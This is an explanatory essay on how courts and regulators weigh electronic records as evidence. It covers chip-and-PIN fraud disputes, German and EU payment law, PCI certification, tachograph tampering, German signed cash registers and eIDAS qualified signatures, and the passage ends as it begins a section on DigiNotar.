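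The bank could in principle have noticed the discrepancy between the terminal's and the chip's records. The terminal reported no failed check and the chip reported no PIN, but this combination also occurs when a terminal has no keypad. A British standard required terminals to also send the verification method they had recorded, which would have exposed the contradiction. Either the banks did not compare this with the chip's report, or the data did not reach them intact. The flaw did not affect cash machines or the German and Swiss cards tested.

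Some in the industry replied that the equipment was too bulky and that a thief had too little time before the owner cancelled the card. By 2011 a French gang was using stolen cards in this way, with the extra electronics built into the card. Chip and PIN had reduced fraud on lost and stolen cards, as others pointed out, but total British losses, including cheques and online banking, rose from £563 million in 2004 to £704 million in 2008. Murdoch and colleagues think that EMV simply moved fraud elsewhere, though nobody knows what the total would have been without it.

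Once the bank has verified the MAC, a court can rely on the chip's own report of whether it checked a PIN, but it can't rely on the receipt for this. When Murdoch and colleagues asked banks for the chip's report on behalf of fraud victims, the banks almost always refused. One customer, whose card a thief had used while he was on holiday, got his money back only because the merchant's receipt happened to include the terminal's list of checks, which showed that the shop had fallen back to a paper signature. The bank had insisted that its records showed a PIN. In another dispute in 2009, an official adjudicator relied on the words "Verified by PIN" and held the customer liable.

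### *Job v Halifax*

Alain Job sued his bank over eight cash withdrawals totalling £2,100, made from two machines near his home in Reading in February and March 2006. He said that he had always had the card and that nobody else knew the PIN. Both sides accepted that his claim would fail if the bank proved that his card and PIN had been used and if it ruled out a system error or an outside fraud. Nottingham County Court decided the case in June 2009.

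The bank's main evidence was a printout of its transaction log, which one of its own cryptography specialists had to interpret. He explained that a withdrawal using the magnetic stripe, which is much easier to copy than the chip, would have looked different in the log. The bank had destroyed the cryptograms after 180 days, although Job had already disputed the withdrawals. According to Murdoch and colleagues, this went against Visa's guidelines. Even if the bank had kept the cryptograms, an outsider could not have checked them without the card's key, which the bank did not store and said it could not produce.

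Murdoch was Job's expert witness, which is relevant when reading his later work on the subject. He conceded that system failures were rare but argued that this was irrelevant because the court was considering a disputed withdrawal, not a random one. In an invented example, one of ten million withdrawals results from a fault or an undetected attack, and two were made by customers who lie about them or by relatives who borrowed the card. If all three customers complain, a third of the complaints are justified, even though failures are extremely rare. No public statistics existed from which to calculate the real proportion. The judge felt that Murdoch was avoiding a comparison between the bank's explanation and the alternatives.

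Judge Inglis rejected the argument that the bank had to demonstrate every step of the process. He inferred that somebody had used Job's own card and PIN, because there was no known successful attack on such transactions and no evidence of a system failure. The circumstances also supported this inference, since the withdrawals came from machines that Job regularly used and stopped before he reported them. The judge did not decide whether Job had made the withdrawals, authorised them or been grossly negligent with his card and PIN. He ordered Job to pay £15,000, several times the sum in dispute, towards the bank's pre-trial costs.

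The log had no special legal status, and the judge weighed it with the other evidence. He stressed that his decision had no wider significance. He also warned that another court might hold the destruction of the original data against a bank if the circumstances were less helpful, and that nobody should assume a computer system was working properly.

### When German courts infer carelessness from a PIN

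Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), has made this kind of inference, which lawyers call prima facie evidence, a general rule. Like other inferences from ordinary experience in German law, the inference fails if the opponent shows facts that make a different cause a serious possibility.

In the leading case, from 2004, a woman said that a thief had taken her purse at a city festival between 3 and 5 p.m. Somebody used her card and the correct PIN to withdraw 1,000 marks at 5:30 p.m. and another 1,000 the next morning. She had stored the PIN in her mobile phone, disguised as a telephone number, and the thief had not taken the phone. The court nevertheless inferred that she had written the PIN on the card or kept the two together. This was gross negligence under the bank's terms, so she bore the loss.

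The inference depended on evidence about the system. A court expert reported that nobody could calculate a PIN from the data on a card without the bank's 128-bit key, and that no computer could find that key at any price. Germany's federal office for information security had given the savings banks' association a similar assessment in 2001. The lower courts had been divided, as *Savings Bank liability for abuse of an ec-card* (Eßer and Kritter, 2009) explains, but many of the decisions in favour of customers concerned an older system with 56-bit keys, which the banks had replaced in 1997. The court dismissed attacks by bank employees as theoretical, because the expert knew of none. A customer could still argue that a thief had watched her type the PIN, but normally only if the theft followed soon afterwards. This customer said that she had not withdrawn any money with the card that day.

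She objected that the rule in effect reversed the burden of proof, since no customer can find flaws in a bank's computers. The court answered that the bank would have to prove its case in full once she showed that something less typical might have happened. Eßer points out that this is hard to show in practice, because a customer cannot prove that the PIN was not written on a stolen card.

In 2011 the court limited the inference to withdrawals made with the original card rather than a copy. Andreß (2014) reports in *Die PIN im Geldbeutel* that a Munich court applied the inference to a 76-year-old woman's claim. The ombudsman of the BVR, the German cooperative banks' association, found for customers who rebutted the inference, according to the association's report for 2019.

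### The night-time transfer of €235,000

The Bundesgerichtshof set a stricter rule for online banking in *Missbrauch des Online-Bankings* (2016). In July 2011, while a savings bank was changing its computer system, accounts became inaccessible and some payments went through twice. On a Friday the bank mistakenly credited a company with about €239,000. At 23:29 that night, somebody used the managing director's PIN and a one-time code the bank had sent to the company's mobile phone to transfer €235,000 to a lawyer. The director said he had been on holiday and had left the phone with an employee, who took the text message for spam. The lower courts found for the bank without hearing any witnesses.

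The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back. It held that a correct record of the PIN and code is not enough to infer that the customer authorised a payment. The court must first establish that the security procedure was practically impossible to defeat, judged by current knowledge, and that it was properly applied and worked without error in the case at hand. Büth (2018), in *Germany; evidentiary principles regarding disputed payment orders in online banking*, lists what the first condition means for online banking:

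- the procedure stays secure even if the customer's devices are compromised;
- unauthorised people cannot get at the transmission route;
- the code works only for the particular transaction;
- the customer can check the complete, unaltered payment before releasing it.

The bank has to prove all this in each case, because systems and attacks change quickly. The customer does not have to show how an attacker got in, or even that the phone was infected. Facts from outside the bank's system are enough if they suggest a serious possibility of misuse, and the director's holiday could be such a fact. The court also refused to extend the 2004 inference to online banking. If a fraudster gets through with valid codes, experience does not show that the customer must have been grossly negligent.

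When the case returned to the appeal court in Schleswig in 2017, the bank could not meet the new test because it had updated its system so much that nobody could reconstruct its state in July 2011. The customer won. The bank in *Job v Halifax* had also lost its cryptograms but still won, mainly because the English judge accepted circumstantial evidence in their place.

The 2016 ruling favours banks too much in one respect. According to Büth, weaknesses that become known only after the disputed payment do not prevent the inference. A flaw like the one in chip and PIN can exist for years before anyone publishes it, so some customers could be victims of an attack that the court must treat as impossible.

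### Article 72

The German rules operate within EU law. Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive (2015) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency of its service affected the payment. Even then, the recorded use of a card or code is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. If the bank alleges fraud or gross negligence, it must also supply supporting evidence.

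*Security Protocols and Evidence* (Murdoch and Anderson, 2014) compares the 2005 draft of the first directive with the text adopted in 2007. The draft said that a record of use "shall not, of itself, be sufficient". The final version added "necessarily", so a record could sometimes be sufficient. The paper links the change to lobbying by banks, but the Barclays submission it quotes dates from 2002 and cannot by itself explain an amendment made after 2005. The Bundesgerichtshof offers the more neutral explanation that the legislature wanted to leave national courts free to weigh all the evidence. The court relied on the added wording when it held that EU law permits prima facie inferences. The 2015 requirement of supporting evidence makes it harder to defend inferring gross negligence from the use of a PIN alone.

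The Bundesgerichtshof (2024) confirmed, for payments under the older rules, that the bank has to prove authorisation even when the customer sues. But winning on authorisation does not guarantee a refund. In a case the Bundesgerichtshof (2026) decided in March, a fraudster posing as a bank employee telephoned a tradesman's wife and persuaded her to generate codes on a small card reader and read them out. He used them to transfer €39,454. The court treated the transfers as unauthorised although every code was valid. However, it found that the bank had a claim for damages of the same amount, because giving out codes over the telephone to an unknown caller was grossly negligent. The wife had testified to what she did, and a bank employee had demonstrated the card reader in court to show what she must have seen on its display, so the bank did not need a prima facie inference to establish gross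 negligence.

Unless the customer acted fraudulently, a bank loses that claim if it did not require "strong customer authentication", which means at least two independent elements, such as a card that the customer possesses and a PIN that the customer knows. For online transfers, the authentication code must also be tied to the amount and the payee. The tradesman argued that the card reader should have displayed the payee's name, but the court held that the account number was enough. The Bundesgerichtshof (2025) had already decided that only the authentication of the transfer itself matters, not that of the login. Meeting this technical standard is therefore a legal condition for the claim, but the bank still has to prove the customer's gross negligence.

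The European Commission proposed in June 2023 to replace the directive's conduct rules with a directly applicable regulation, and Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Even under the Commission's draft, the regulation would apply only 18 months after it entered into force, so national laws based on Article 72 still govern these disputes in late 2026. The draft kept the rule on recorded use and added a refund for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, unless they were grossly negligent. The tradesman probably would not have qualified for this refund, because he held a business account.

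### Liability by contract, or better evidence

Banks have a reasonable argument for settling liability by contract. They cannot see who is at the keypad, but the customer decides whether to write down the PIN or tell it to a relative. If a bare denial always led to a refund, honest customers would end up paying for dishonest ones. In its 2002 submission to the EU, Barclays said its contracts made its records conclusive except for obvious errors. In return, it accepted a duty to prove that it had executed payments accurately. The card schemes also used liability to spread chip technology. A merchant who accepted a paper signature bore the loss from a disputed payment, but if the customer used a PIN, the loss moved to the customer. This gave merchants a good reason to buy PIN terminals.

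Critics object that whoever designs a system should pay when it fails, because otherwise they have little reason to repair it. Murdoch and Anderson cite the British Crime Survey for 2008/09, in which 44 per cent of card fraud victims did not get all their money back. American cardholders faced much less risk because their liability was capped at $50, the limit Biddle compared with Utah's rules. EU law now largely reflects the critics' position on consumers. The preamble to the 2015 directive states that terms shifting the burden of proof to the consumer should be void. Businesses, however, can agree with their banks that Article 72 does not apply.

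Murdoch and Anderson would rather make the evidence good enough that these rules seldom decide the outcome. They propose five principles for payment systems, several of which address problems in the cases above. A bank should be able to disclose all the data from a payment, and the keys needed to check it, without endangering other cards. Designers should test the procedures that police, lawyers and experts will follow, just as they test payments. The parts of the system that the evidence depends on should have a public specification. EMV's core documents alone ran to 707 pages in 2010, and important details were secret. Independent experts appointed by the regulator should review the forensic procedures regularly.

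The remaining principle, and the most original, is that a system should be "failure-evident", so that an attacker who defeats the payment checks does not automatically defeat the evidence too. Repeating the ordinary checks in court achieves little, since a successful fraud must already have passed them. The system should therefore have at least one check that it makes only after a dispute.

Their design for EMV adds a log to the card, with separate keys from those used for payments. After each payment the card derives a new log key from the old one by a process that cannot be reversed, so somebody who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. The bank stores the entries and prints a value derived from them on the customer's statement, so it cannot later change the entries without being detected. Because the log keys cannot authorise payments, the bank can give them to the customer's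 expert. A single bank could introduce the scheme without waiting for the rest of the industry.

Such a log would have helped in Job's case, since it could have shown whether his card made the withdrawals. It would not have shown who typed the PIN, or whether he had been careless with it. It would not have helped the tradesman either, because nobody disputed which card had produced the codes. Murdoch and Anderson acknowledge some drawbacks, including the privacy risk of a card that stores a record of its owner's purchases.

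### Certificates for merchants and terminals

Card data can also leak from the businesses that handle it. In 2004 the major card schemes published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), with twelve main requirements on matters such as encryption, access control and security testing. The schemes impose this private standard by contract on the banks that serve merchants, and those banks impose it on the merchants.

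Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than six million Visa payments a year needs an annual assessment, usually by an outside firm that the standard's governing council has approved. The assessor inspects a sample of systems, interviews staff and writes a report on compliance. An approved company also scans the merchant's internet-facing systems every three months. Most smaller merchants only complete a self-assessment questionnaire. The merchant chooses and pays the assessor, just as Utah's certificate authorities chose and paid their auditors.

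Payment terminals go through separate laboratory certification, which has a poor record. *How Smartcard Payment Systems Fail* (2014), Black Hat's summary of a talk by Anderson, says the certification system "wasn't fit for purpose". Earlier research by Drimer and colleagues showed that an attacker could hide a tap inside terminals then in use and record the PIN and enough card data to make a magnetic-stripe copy.

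Three American states turned all or part of the merchant standard into law.

| State | Duty | Protection from liability |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (2007) | Do not keep security codes, PIN data or full magnetic-stripe data after a payment is authorised (48 hours later for debit payments with a PIN) | None for certified firms; a firm that breaks the rule and suffers a breach must reimburse card issuers |
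| Nevada (in force 2010) | Businesses that accept cards must comply with the current PCI DSS | No damages for a breach if the firm complied with the statute and did not cause the breach by gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| Washington (in force 2010) | Large merchants and processors must take reasonable care of card data, or pay banks' costs of replacing cards after a breach | No liability for these costs if the data was encrypted, or if an annual assessment less than a year before the breach had validated the firm's PCI compliance |

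Nevada's safe harbour requires a firm to have actually complied, so a certificate is only evidence of compliance, whereas under Washington's the certificate itself is enough. The Washington statute makes the assessment "nonrevocable" for this purpose, so nobody can withdraw it after a breach and remove the firm's protection.

That clause addressed a problem illustrated by the breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a large processor. Intruders first broke into Heartland's corporate network in December 2007. An assessor certified the company in April 2008, and in January 2009 Heartland announced that the intruders had stolen card data from its network. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms that March, and a Visa executive stated that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. If investigators look for failings only after a theft, and any failing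 cancels the certificate, nobody can ever show that the standard failed, and the certificate is no use to the firm when it needs it.

An assessor certified the retailer Target in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers after entering its network with a refrigeration contractor's login details. In Washington, the certificate would have met the safe harbour's condition, so the statute would not have let banks recover their card-replacement costs. Heartland's certificate would have had the same effect for data stolen over the following year, if the law had existed by then. In Nevada, each company would have had to prove that it had actually complied, despite any contrary findings by the investigators.

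Washington's rule gives firms certainty at the banks' expense, and a firm that wants only legal protection can buy the most lenient assessment available. Nevada's rule gives firms a better reason to be secure but little assurance in advance that they will be protected, because a business with thousands of tills can hardly prove that every till met every requirement on the day of a theft.

Minnesota prohibited a specific practice, storing certain card data, instead of relying on certificates, and a court can investigate directly whether a company did this. The banks sued Target in Minnesota, its home state, partly under this law. Target argued that the thieves had copied the data as customers swiped their cards, not from anything it had stored. In December 2014 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed, and Target settled with the banks before any court decided what it had stored.

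## Tachographs and cash registers that sign their own records

In the card disputes, the banks designed the system and decided which records to keep. For European lorries and German cash registers, the state prescribes the recording device, has it tested and sends officials to read its signed output. This arrangement comes close to proof of compliance, because a lorry driver hands over the device's record to show that he took his rest.

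EU law generally lets a driver drive for nine hours a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The limits apply to lorries over 3.5 tonnes and to larger passenger vehicles. Since July 2026 they have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders, according to the European Labour Authority. Lorries first registered since May 2006 have a digital tachograph, which replaced a device that marked a waxed paper disc.

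### From the gearbox to the inspector

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) describes the tachograph, and a technical annex to a later regulation specifies it in detail. A motion sensor at the gearbox sends a speed and distance signal to the vehicle unit in the cab, which contains a clock, a memory, a printer and slots for two cards. The driver card is a personal smart card, issued by the driver's home country, that stores a copy of the record of the driver's activities. The card and the unit check each other's certificates, which lead back to a European root key.

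The unit records driving automatically when the wheels turn, but the driver manually selects rest, other work or availability when they stop. The regulation defines "downloading" as copying the stored files together with their digital signature, so an inspector can also check the copies on a haulier's office computer.

Before selling a tachograph, a manufacturer needs three certificates, one each for security, correct functioning and compatibility with other approved equipment. It must then look for new weaknesses at least every two years. The body that certified the security also tests whether people with publicly available knowledge could exploit known weaknesses, and the national authority can withdraw its approval if the manufacturer does not fix them.

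Only approved workshops may install and calibrate tachographs. They seal the vulnerable connections, including the one between sensor and gearbox, and inspect the equipment at least every two years. They also set the number of sensor pulses that the unit counts as a kilometre. If the correct number is 8,000 and a dishonest mechanic enters 8,800, the signed record will show 80 km/h when the lorry is travelling at 88. The workshop is therefore part of the root of trust, along with the keys and the manufacturer.

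That trust has often been misplaced. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) cites an estimate that around 30 per cent of workshops for the older, analogue devices had been involved in fraud. Workshops run by hauliers were a particular worry. The Netherlands responded with random checks that made workshops repeat a calibration they had just done, in front of the nearest available inspector. The 2014 regulation requires an audit of each workshop's procedures every two years and unannounced technical audits of at least a tenth of workshops every year.

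At the roadside, an officer uses a control card to read the tachograph and compares the recorded hours with the legal limits. The driver must be able to produce his card and any printouts and handwritten records for that day and the previous 56 days. Officers can also examine a haulier's files at its premises. The regulation lets them check compliance by analysing this data, but does not create a presumption that a correctly signed record is true. National law determines the record's weight in court and the penalties.

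Officers can query newer tachographs by radio while the lorry is moving. The reply lists warning signs such as a sensor fault, a long power cut or driving without a valid card. The regulation forbids automatic fines based on the reply. An officer may use it only to decide which lorries to stop, and must delete it within three hours unless it points to tampering or misuse.

### A magnet on the sensor

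Suppose a driver reaches his nine-hour limit near Lyon but wants to be in Milan by morning. He puts a strong magnet on the motion sensor so that it can't detect the turning gear. The sensor then reports over its encrypted connection that the lorry is stationary, the vehicle unit records a night's rest, and the driver card stores a copy. Every signature verifies because nobody has altered the data since the unit recorded it, but the entry is no better as evidence than the backup log that always recorded "encrypted".

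Since a 2009 amendment to the specifications, tachographs have had to resist magnetic fields better and compare the sensor's signal with an independent source, such as satellite positioning. If a magnet still disturbs the sensor, the unit should store a fault. The newest tachographs also record the lorry's position at the start and end of the working day, at borders, when loading or unloading, and after every three hours of accumulated driving. A magnet would prevent the three-hour entries, because the tachograph would not count any driving time, but the other positions would still show that the lorry had moved while the driver was recorded as resting.

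Even without satellite data, the record may show the lorry dropping from motorway speed to zero impossibly fast when the magnet took effect. A broken seal is another clue, though in 2011 forged seals were easy to buy online. Some devices alter the sensor's encrypted signal instead of blocking it. The European Commission expected the 2009 changes to make tampering harder but not impossible, and tampering continues. In November 2026 the Spanish Guardia Civil arrested two drivers on suspicion of falsifying records, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026).

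An officer with reasonable suspicion can send the lorry to a workshop, which can look for a hidden device and remove it as evidence. But in a French example the Commission describes, police found clear signs of fraud on lorries they stopped at night and could not have them examined until morning. Unless the police had immobilised the lorry, its driver could get rid of the evidence overnight.

The regulation also bans carrying any device that could falsify the data. This makes enforcement easier because proving that a magnet was in the cab is much easier than proving on which nights the driver used it. In Germany, using such a device is a crime, and a company can be fined up to €15,000 for an installed device that nobody has used, or €30,000 for a repeat offence, according to an interview with a police network official in Pluton Logistics' *Driving with Another Driver’s Card Remains a Very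 “Popular” Offense*.

Many false records need no special equipment. Police organisations told the Commission informally that about 40 per cent of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, compared with about 30 per cent for magnets and similar devices. A driver may borrow a colleague's card, or report his own lost and obtain a second one. As with a bank card and PIN, the system verifies the card but not the person using it. National card registers, which the authorities must check before issuing a card, make duplicates harder to get but do not prevent borrowing. Some drivers leave the card out. Danish police fined one of them 108,000 kroner, about €14,500, for an illegal tachograph and sixteen trips without a card (Transport Online, *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro*, 2026). A driver can also select "rest" while he unloads the lorry,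 because the motion sensor registers only that the lorry is stationary.

### How much cheating inspectors find

Official figures on recording equipment offences use different measures. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found about 300,000 such offences in nine million roadside checks, or roughly 3 per cent. In 2021 and 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), inspectors checked 111.7 million working days, 4.7 per cent of the total, and found 3.03 million offences of all kinds. About 12 per cent of these, or some 360,000, concerned recording equipment, a category that includes both faulty and misused tachographs.

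Police find outright manipulation much less often. In an operation in October 2020, officers detected 321 cases in 206,304 lorries, about one in 640, according to *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* by ROADPOL, the European traffic police network. None of these figures measures how many drivers cheat, because officers tend to stop lorries that look suspicious, which raises the rate, and miss well-hidden devices, which lowers it. British authorities reportedly found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 per cent of their checks around 2010, but such a large difference probably reflects how officers were trained and chose lorries as much as how British drivers behaved.

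Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days at hauliers' premises in 2021 and 2022, but only 2.11 at the roadside. The European Commission concludes that premises checks are more efficient. This is plausible because an inspector in an office has more time and more records to compare, but the gap may partly reflect which firms the inspectors chose to visit. Officers also need training and equipment to make use of signed records, yet the number trained to analyse digital records fell from 20,058 to 17,081 in two years, and the units of analysis equipment fell from 13,031 to 8,336. Downloading the records also takes time. In 2011, downloading a vehicle unit took between 15 minutes and an hour, so officers often read only the driver card, which took a few minutes but contained less data.

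Hauliers complain about the expense. In 2011 the Commission estimated the administrative burden of the driving-time rules at €2.7 billion a year, in an industry where most firms have fewer than ten employees. Hauliers operating across borders then had to replace working tachographs with the newest model by August 2025. Using a survey from that June, the road transport association IRU (2025) projected that 10.7 per cent of the French devices and 18.5 per cent of the Polish ones would not be replaced in time.

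Supporters of digital tachographs can argue that the old paper discs were easier to falsify, and in 2011 enforcement bodies widely agreed that the digital version was a great improvement. But the Commission had no historical data on fraud to measure the improvement.

### Germany's signed tills

Unlike a tachograph, which has a motion sensor, a cash register records only what somebody types into it, and for a long time even those records were unreliable. A restaurant owner could delete some of the day's sales after closing time, sometimes with software made for the purpose, and pay tax only on the rest. According to a Bundestag paper, people could delete or change the data without detection.

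Germany added section 146a to its Fiscal Code in December 2016. Since 2020, the section has required anyone who uses an electronic till to record each transaction individually, completely, correctly, promptly and in order, and to protect the records with a certified security device. The device consists of a security module, a storage medium and a digital interface, and may be as small as a memory card. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Kassensicherungsverordnung*, an ordinance known as KassenSichV, sets out what the device must do, and guideline TR-03153 from the federal information security office BSI (2018) specifies how. The BSI certifies products from competing manufacturers against the guideline. Owners of some older tills that could not take the device had until the end of 2022 to replace them.

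Suppose a waiter enters the first drink for a table. The till sends a signal to the security device, which assigns the next transaction number, say 4,018, adds the time from its own clock and signs the entry. When the guests pay, the till sends the final amounts and the device signs again. A separate counter goes up with every signature. The till prints the transaction number on the receipt, and the device stores the signed data for the tax office.

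An auditor can later demand an export in a standard format and check it by computer. If the owner has changed €90 to €9, the signature check fails. If he has deleted the whole sale, the numbers jump from 4,017 to 4,019. Deleting the last sales of the evening also leaves a gap, because the device continues counting from the true total the next morning. The device also numbers orders that the waiter abandons halfway.

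### A kebab that nobody typed in

Suppose a customer at a snack bar pays €8 in cash for a kebab, and the owner puts the money in the drawer without entering the sale in the till. The previous recorded sale was number 4,017 and the next will be 4,018, so there is no gap, and every signature verifies. The counters show that the file contains every sale the device received, but not that it contains every sale the shop made, and a signed log of an AI system has the same limit.

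Hiding a sale this way is easier than fitting a magnet, because the owner only has to leave the till unused. But the customer witnesses the sale, and the 2016 Act introduced a duty to issue a receipt for every sale, partly so that customers and officials could notice when the till had not been used. Few customers inspect receipts for small purchases, and shopkeepers, especially bakers, complained about printing slips that people threw away. The coalition agreement of Germany's 2025 government promised to abolish the duty.

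The main check is an unannounced visit under section 146b of the Fiscal Code. A tax official can watch sales as an ordinary customer would, buy something, and then identify himself and ask for the till data. He can also count the cash in the drawer and compare it with the recorded total. In a full audit, officials can compare sales with purchases. If a snack bar bought meat for 30,000 kebabs but recorded only 18,000 sales, the owner would have to explain the difference. The counters in a registered till can't reveal sales made on a second till that the tax office does not know about, so owners also have to register their tills.

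The Act left a larger loophole by not requiring anyone to have an electronic till. A trader could keep an open cash box and count it each day. The coalition agreement proposed compulsory tills from 2027 for businesses with annual turnover above €100,000.

Firms that did use electronic tills found the rules complicated. According to a guide for owners by the ZDH, the confederation of German skilled crafts, they have to follow the ordinance, technical guidelines and several sets of official guidance as well as the Act. The finance ministry rewrote its guidance on section 146a, *AEAO zu § 146a* (2023), with effect from January 2024. It is hard to tell how much tax these measures have recovered. Politicians often quoted a rough estimate from before the devices existed, which put losses from till fraud at up to €10 billion a year.

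### When the tax office must accept the books

The device's legal value comes mainly from section 158 of the Fiscal Code, which predates the device and applies to all business records. If a firm's books comply with the record-keeping rules, the tax office must base its assessment on them unless the circumstances give reason to doubt that they are correct. This is close to a rebuttable presumption that the figures are correct, which is much broader than a presumption about a file's origin and integrity. The tax office can rebut it by showing good grounds for doubt, without having to prove the true turnover.

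A firm can lose this protection if its records are missing or defective. The tax office may then estimate the turnover under section 162, for example by adding a percentage to the declared sales. The Federal Fiscal Court has long held that a formal defect justifies an estimate only as far as it casts doubt on the figures, so a brief, documented failure of the security device should do less harm than a month of missing transactions. Since 2023, a firm also loses the protection to the extent that it fails to supply its till data through the prescribed interface. An owner who uses a till without the certified device risks a fine of up to €25,000, whether or not he has evaded any tax.

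The owner of the snack bar has a certified device, a complete sequence of numbers and an export in the right format. But if an official bought a kebab there at 12:40 and the export doesn't show the sale, the tax office has reason to doubt the books and can start asking how many other sales are missing.

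## The EU system of supervised trust services since 2014

A German tax official can check a till's records by making a test purchase, but a supplier in Lisbon who receives a signed order from Sofia has to trust the firm that issued the signer's certificate. The European Union's eIDAS regulation makes public authorities responsible for checking such firms. It replaced Directive 1999/93/EC on 1 July 2016 and applies directly in every Member State.

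### Three requirements for a qualified signature

Almost any electronic data that a person uses to sign counts as an electronic signature under eIDAS, including a typed name. A signature is "qualified" only if it meets three requirements at once:

- **Advanced signature.** The signature meets the 1999 directive's tests for an advanced signature, one of which eIDAS relaxes.
- **Certified device.** The device that makes the signature keeps the key secret, prevents anyone from deriving it and lets the signer stop others from using it. It must not alter the document or prevent the signer from seeing it first.
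- **Qualified certificate.** A qualified provider has checked the signer's identity and issued a certificate with the prescribed contents.

eIDAS relaxed the test for control of the signer's private key. The directive required "sole control", but eIDAS requires only that the signer can keep sole control "with a high level of confidence". This allows a provider to keep Alice's key on its own secure hardware, so that she can sign from her phone without a card. Because the provider might then be able to sign as her, eIDAS reserves this service for qualified providers, which may copy her key only for backup.

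The provider can check Alice's identity in person, through a high-security electronic identity, or from another qualified signature she already has. It can also use another method, such as a video call, if an outside assessor confirms that it identifies people with a high level of confidence.

### From the assessor to the trusted list

The outside assessor that reports on a new provider must be officially accredited for this work. The supervisor has to reach its own conclusion, normally within three months, rather than simply adopt the report. The provider can go on the country's trusted list only after that.

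The list is a signed file that software can read. Suppose Alice, in Sofia, signs a contract with Bob, in Lisbon. Bob's software checks her signature against her certificate, and her certificate against her provider's. It then looks for the provider on the Bulgarian list. To check that the list is genuine, it uses a certificate that Bulgaria sent to the European Commission and that the Commission publishes in its own signed file. The chain ends with public authorities, as Utah had intended for its licensed authorities.

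Every other Member State must recognise a qualified signature based on a Bulgarian certificate. Bob therefore depends on the Bulgarian supervisor, which he has probably never heard of. A provider might also choose to set up in the country with the least demanding supervisor.

Besides undergoing regular audits and reporting breaches, a provider must have a plan for closing and keep the records that courts may need, even after it closes. If Alice reports a stolen key, the provider must publish the revocation of her certificate within 24 hours, and the revocation is permanent.

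Article 13 governs a provider's liability when it breaches its duties. Suppose a qualified provider issues a certificate in Alice's name to an impostor, who orders €40,000 of furniture from Bob and disappears. Bob can sue the provider even though he has no contract with it. He has to prove that the provider broke its duty to check identity and that this caused his loss. He doesn't have to prove intention or negligence, because qualified providers are presumed to be at fault.

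This is close to the notary model that Biddle compared with the Utah Act, and much better for Bob than Utah's rule. However, if the provider told its customers in advance that a certificate was only for deals up to €10,000, and Bob could see this limit, the provider does not owe damages for use above that amount. eIDAS requires providers to have enough money or insurance to pay claims, but does not set an amount.

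### Different effects for signatures and seals

eIDAS reserves electronic signatures for individuals and electronic seals for organisations. Article 25 gives a qualified signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Under Article 35, data with a qualified seal is presumed to be intact and to come from its stated origin.

A seal's legal effect is more uniform across the EU than a signature's. If a chemicals firm seals a safety report, a court in any member state presumes that the file is unchanged and came from the firm. If the firm's director signs the report instead, the signature's evidential effect depends on how national law treats handwritten signatures. A likely reason for the difference is that a seal does not express anyone's consent, so the EU could give it a fixed effect without interfering in national contract law, which eIDAS does not change. Even the seal's effect is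 not fully uniform, because Article 35 does not say how much evidence is needed to rebut the presumption.

### A Bulgarian tax notice

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber) of 29 February 2024* (2024) explains how far an opponent can challenge a qualified signature. In January 2021, after an audit, the Bulgarian revenue authority told the company V.B. Trade to pay about €349,000 in corporation tax and about €98,500 in interest. All the authority's audit documents were electronic, and the authority said they carried qualified signatures.

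V.B. Trade argued before the administrative court in Veliko Tarnovo that the documents were invalid because the officials had not duly signed them with qualified signatures, and it asked the court to appoint an information technology expert to examine this. The director of the authority's appeals office replied that eIDAS made any challenge to a qualified signature inadmissible. He assumed that the signatures were qualified, which was the point in dispute.

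The Bulgarian judges asked the EU's Court of Justice whether they had to treat the authorship of a qualified signature as established beyond dispute. In October 2022, the Court first decided *Ekofrukt*, a similar case from the same Bulgarian court in which a company was fighting a VAT assessment. The law firm DPC's *ECJ with new interpretations on the concept of ‘qualified electronic signature’* (2022) reports that the provider in that case had labelled the signatures "professional electronic signatures", a term that eIDAS does not use, and had written the signers' names in Latin letters rather than the Cyrillic they would normally use.

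The Court of Justice held that the label did not matter, and that the Latin spelling did not matter either if the signature still identified the signer. If a party challenges a signature's qualified status, the national court must check the three requirements itself. Bulgarian law requires a qualified signature on official decisions, so a court may declare a decision void if its signature is not qualified, and the non-discrimination rule in eIDAS does not prevent this.

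In *V.B. Trade* the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to signatures that do meet the requirements. Once a signature is proven to meet them, its existence and claimed authorship count as established. This goes somewhat further than the text of Article 25, but the signature can still be disputed. The Court saw "no reason" to treat a qualified signature better than a handwritten one, so if national law lets a party dispute a handwritten signature, it must let the party dispute a qualified one too. A Bulgarian court can therefore refuse to give a qualified signature evidential value in forgery proceedings, provided that the same procedure applies to handwritten signatures. The director had already accepted this in his written submissions.

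It follows from the ruling that the Bulgarian court could not refuse to appoint an expert merely because the signatures were qualified, if it would have appointed one for a disputed handwritten signature. The Court of Justice did not order it to appoint an expert, and did not decide whether the officials' signatures were qualified or whether V.B. Trade owed the tax.

Even under the same procedures, a qualified signature can be harder to challenge than a handwritten one. A handwriting expert needs the document and some samples of the person's writing. An expert examining a qualified signature may need the provider's records of the identity check and the certification papers for the device. The duty to keep evidence for court proceedings is valuable because such evidence may otherwise be lost, as it was when Alain Job's bank destroyed the cryptograms that might have helped to settle his case.

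### DigiNotar and the notaries' signatures

The biggest known failure of a European provider of qualified certificates happened under the older directive, when DigiNotar was attacked in 2011. DigiNotar, which began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries, issued certificates for websites and government services as well as qualified certificates for signatures. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack in *Black Tulip* for the Dutch security firm Fox-IT.

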